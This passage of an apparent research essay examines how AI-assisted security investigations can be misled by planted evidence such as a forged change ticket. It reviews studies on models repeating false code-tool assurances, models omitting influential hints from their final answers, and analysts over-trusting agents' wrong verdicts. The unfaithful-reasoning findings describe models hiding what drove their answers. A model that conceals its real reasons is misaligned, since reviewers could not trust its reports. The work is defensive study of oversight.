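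*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had models judge deception using several psychological theories. The verifiability approach, which looks for details that others could check, was among the most accurate. This agrees with the advice to look for an independent record, but judging whether an account is deceptive is very different from comparing logs.

To test this directly, researchers would give a model four versions of each case: innocent activity, an ordinary intrusion, an intrusion with planted evidence of innocence, and an intrusion in which a crude forgery makes genuine records look doubtful. The model would investigate each version once with no mention of deception, once with a general warning, and once with an instruction to write a specific deception hypothesis and name the record that should contradict it. Researchers would count missed intrusions and false alarms separately,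 because a model that called everything a deception would catch every intrusion. The model would also need access to the independent records.

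## How a structured analysis affects trust in a wrong conclusion

Investigators can test whether somebody planted a record only if they know which account wrote it and which machine stored it. A finished report often leaves out these details, and the person deciding whether to close the case may read only the report.

### From a ticket field to a finding

The 02:10 transfer had no change ticket, which was evidence against routine maintenance. Suppose instead that the intruder had used the vendor's account that evening to file a ticket giving a reason for copying the table. The investigators find the ticket, and it passes through five stages.

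| Stage | Content | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | A reason for the work, the vendor's account as author, the time of filing | Who was using the account |
| Evidence list | "A change ticket covers the transfer" | The author and the time |
| Matrix | Consistent with maintenance, inconsistent with an intrusion | Any sign that the ticket is only a claim |
| Score | Maintenance 75 percent, intrusion 25 percent | The items behind the score |
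| Report | "Planned maintenance, confirmed by a change ticket" | The 25 percent chance of an intrusion |

The score follows from the earlier figures. The four records used to compare maintenance with an intrusion included the missing ticket and gave a 92 percent probability of an intrusion. If a ticket accompanies 80 percent of genuine maintenance and 10 percent of intrusions, finding one lowers that probability to 25 percent. But if one intruder in five would forge a ticket, the probability rises to 48 percent. Investigators have little reason to make this correction if they don't know that the suspect account wrote the ticket, and the evidence list no longer names its author.

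Most of these steps look reasonable. A ticket covers the transfer, and tickets are more common in genuine work. With the costs used earlier, even a 25 percent chance of an intrusion would justify a full investigation, but the sentence in the report gives the reader no reason to order one.

Breitinger and colleagues argue that a model's influence matters most at the reporting stage, because everyone eventually relies on the report and the examiner may see the case only through the model's output. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* draws on 2026 interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, one of whom said their team already used model-written report text in daily work. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious risk. One manager feared that people would skip reviewing a model's work once, then repeatedly, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.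 *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites research in which experts usually preferred incident summaries written with AI help, although more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections.

### Claims that models repeat as facts

A model can also treat a claim as fact. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The functions came with notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that the flawed code contained the missing safety check, and others that the fixed code lacked it.

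The false assurances did more harm than the false alarms. In a replication, they lowered the share of real flaws found by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of the seven models, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered any model's accuracy. Models that read that a check was missing usually looked for it and found it, but when they read that the check was there, they more often repeated this as fact and moved on.

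One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but often didn't check for it without being asked.

A change ticket is also an assurance, so a model may treat it the same way. A forged ticket would probably be harder to check than the false notes in Liu and Gao's work, because their models had the code that refuted the notes, while the logs may contain nothing that refutes the ticket.

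### Valid reasoning and precise numbers

A reasoning trace is the written steps, matrix or justification that accompanies a verdict. In the ticket example, a reviewer could check every step of the trace and find no error, because maintenance is the more likely explanation if the ticket is genuine. The reviewer has to check the ticket itself to find the fault. Choi and colleagues' malware experiment also produced orderly but wrong analyses based on a false account of each file.

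The trace might also give the probability of an intrusion as 24.8 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses. If the share of intruders who would forge a ticket could be anywhere from zero to a half, and the prior odds could be half or twice the figure used, the probability could range from 14 to 78 percent. A report that gives this range and names the forgery rate as one of the main causes is more informative than one that gives only 24.8 percent.

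### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons in a trace may not be the ones that determined the verdict. Suppose a model dismisses the 02:10 alert because the alert's title contains the word "backup", but cites the ticket as its reason. A reviewer who showed that the ticket was forged would refute the stated reason but not find the cause of the error.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested how often models fail to mention something that influenced their answers. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. These models write a long "thinking" text before the answer the user sees. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested, Young searched both the thinking text and the answer for words related to the hint.

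| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The first figure ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. In Young's companion study *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints in its reasoning most often, at 89.9 percent. But in 92.5 percent of its cases in the first study, the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. A company that keeps only a model's final report could lose this information, just as it loses the author of a ticket.

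These percentages are approximate. Young's search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long text may contain by chance. Some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Young notes that the choice of detection method can change such measurements by up to 30 percentage points. Even when a model's thinking text mentions a hint, the hint may not have decided the answer. A more direct test is to run the model again without the hint or, in an investigation, without the ticket.

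### Experiments on explanations and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result and check it less than one's own work. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong, using three datasets and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

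*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent on 167 security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a text file with its reasons. This second group was told in the instructions that about 95 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

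The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. For example, he labelled a malicious email "not malicious" and gave a plausible reason that fitted its content. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Email and agent's verdict | Errors with the agent | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | 14% | 35% |
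| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly called not malicious | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Bono concludes that the analysts did not accept the agent's malicious verdicts uncritically, but often accepted its verdicts that malicious emails were harmless. He also argues that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it. That would save a lot of time, but analysts caught 54 percent of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would catch none of them.

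The trial can't show whether the verdict or the written reason misled the analysts, because no group saw verdicts without reasons. The group with the agent also saw the emails in a different order, with the ones the agent called malicious first. A third group of 59 saw the emails in that same order without verdicts or reasons, but the published error rates for each kind of email don't include this group. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

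In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. There were five groups of 25 people, one of which saw no explanations. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
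|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the full reasoning trace as without it. The trace mainly helped people accept right answers. The figures for wrong answers therefore do not support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0 and 46.9 percent could be due to chance.

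A convincing trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When participants said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time. Only 55.8 percent of their judgments were correct in those cases, compared with 66.7 percent when they did not find the trace helpful.

Smaller studies also give mixed results. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes people who deferred to a confidently wrong model in cybersecurity tasks after first answering correctly themselves. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people a chatbot rigged to give some wrong security advice, and found that trust was related to people's familiarity with the task and confidence in their own judgment. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), adding explanations did not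 significantly change how much people said they trusted the model. The evidence that people accept wrong machine advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that written reasons make them more likely to accept it.

### Omissions that readers overlook

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which errors people notice in a reasoning trace. Each of 800 participants saw one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

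Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about two-fifths compared with a neutral one.

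An analysis can omit who wrote the change ticket, or a column for an intruder. Security analysts may be better at noticing such omissions than people reading about moral questions, because they know what an investigation should include. But they can notice them only if the report contains enough detail, and "confirmed by a change ticket" is not enough.

### What a reviewer gains from a trace

Withholding the trace would make errors harder to find. A reviewer who receives only the verdict "maintenance" has to repeat the investigation to check it. With the trace, the reviewer can see that the verdict depends on a ticket, look up its author and call the approver. The models' written reasons allowed Anand and colleagues to notice how heavily the models relied on names when they raised false alarms.

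Many practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted reasons and sources so they could verify a model's assessment. Others warned that a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer and that its citations are not always reliable. An explanation is useful only if the reader checks the evidence behind it, so a report should make the most important checks easy to find.

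### A report that keeps its sources visible

Such a report needs the author and source of each item, the hypotheses investigators considered and dropped, the evidence whose removal would change the verdict, and the checks nobody has made. The table applies this to the ticket example.

| Part of the report | Entry | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Author and source | The vendor's account, which also started the copying, filed the ticket | Sources helped people reject wrong answers, but source lines did not help a model |
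| Dropped hypotheses | Misconfigured backup and malware, because the vendor's session started the copying | Arguments for and against an answer had no clear effect |
| Decisive evidence | Without the ticket, the probability of an intrusion rises from 25 to 72 percent | Explaining what would change a verdict helped in one small study |
| Checks not made | Nobody has called the approver | No direct test |

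If investigators remove the four items one at a time, only removing the ticket makes an intrusion the more likely explanation.

The evidence on whether showing sources helps differs between people and models. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which sources made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers. Liu and Gao tried something similar with a model by printing the relevant line of code beside each note, but this did not help, even when the line contradicted a false note. Rewording assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, raising the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 64 to 82 percent. On new code, the share rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be due to chance.

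Liu and Gao got better results by having the model compare each claim with the code in a separate step, then listing the refuted claims in the material for the final audit. In a test on new code with false assurances, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 54 to 66 percent. The share that qwen-plus found rose from 78 to 84 percent, which was not statistically significant. A report that a model will read may therefore need to include the result of an independent check as well as the name of the ticket's author.

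*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) provides the closest test of showing decisive evidence. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Their accuracy was 65 percent with only a confidence display, 71 percent with a short written reason, 78 percent with a statement of what would change the verdict, and 82 percent with both a confidence display and a written reason. The difference between 78 and 82 percent was not statistically significant.

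The low score for the confidence display is another reason not to rely on a percentage alone. It agrees with a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Palod and colleagues cite. In that study, confidence scores helped people judge how far to trust an AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. However, Rajhans had no group that saw a verdict without an explanation, and does not report separately how people responded to wrong advice. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

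The evidence for listing dropped hypotheses and checks not made is mostly indirect. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment often overlooked missing steps, so naming the gaps may help. Palod and colleagues studied arguments for and against an answer, which only loosely resemble a list of dropped hypotheses, and the effect was uncertain. None of these studies tested the four parts together in an intrusion report.

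Each part also takes time to read. In Rajhans's study, participants took about 21 seconds per alert when shown what would change the verdict and 17 seconds when shown a short written reason, and they found the first task more demanding. A busy reader may skip a long table of sources, so the decisive item should come first. A program should copy that item's author and time directly from the original system, because a model summarising the evidence may leave them out. For the forged ticket, the report could begin: "The vendor's account filed the only ticket for this transfer. Nobody has confirmed the ticket with the approver, and without it an intrusion is the more likely explanation."
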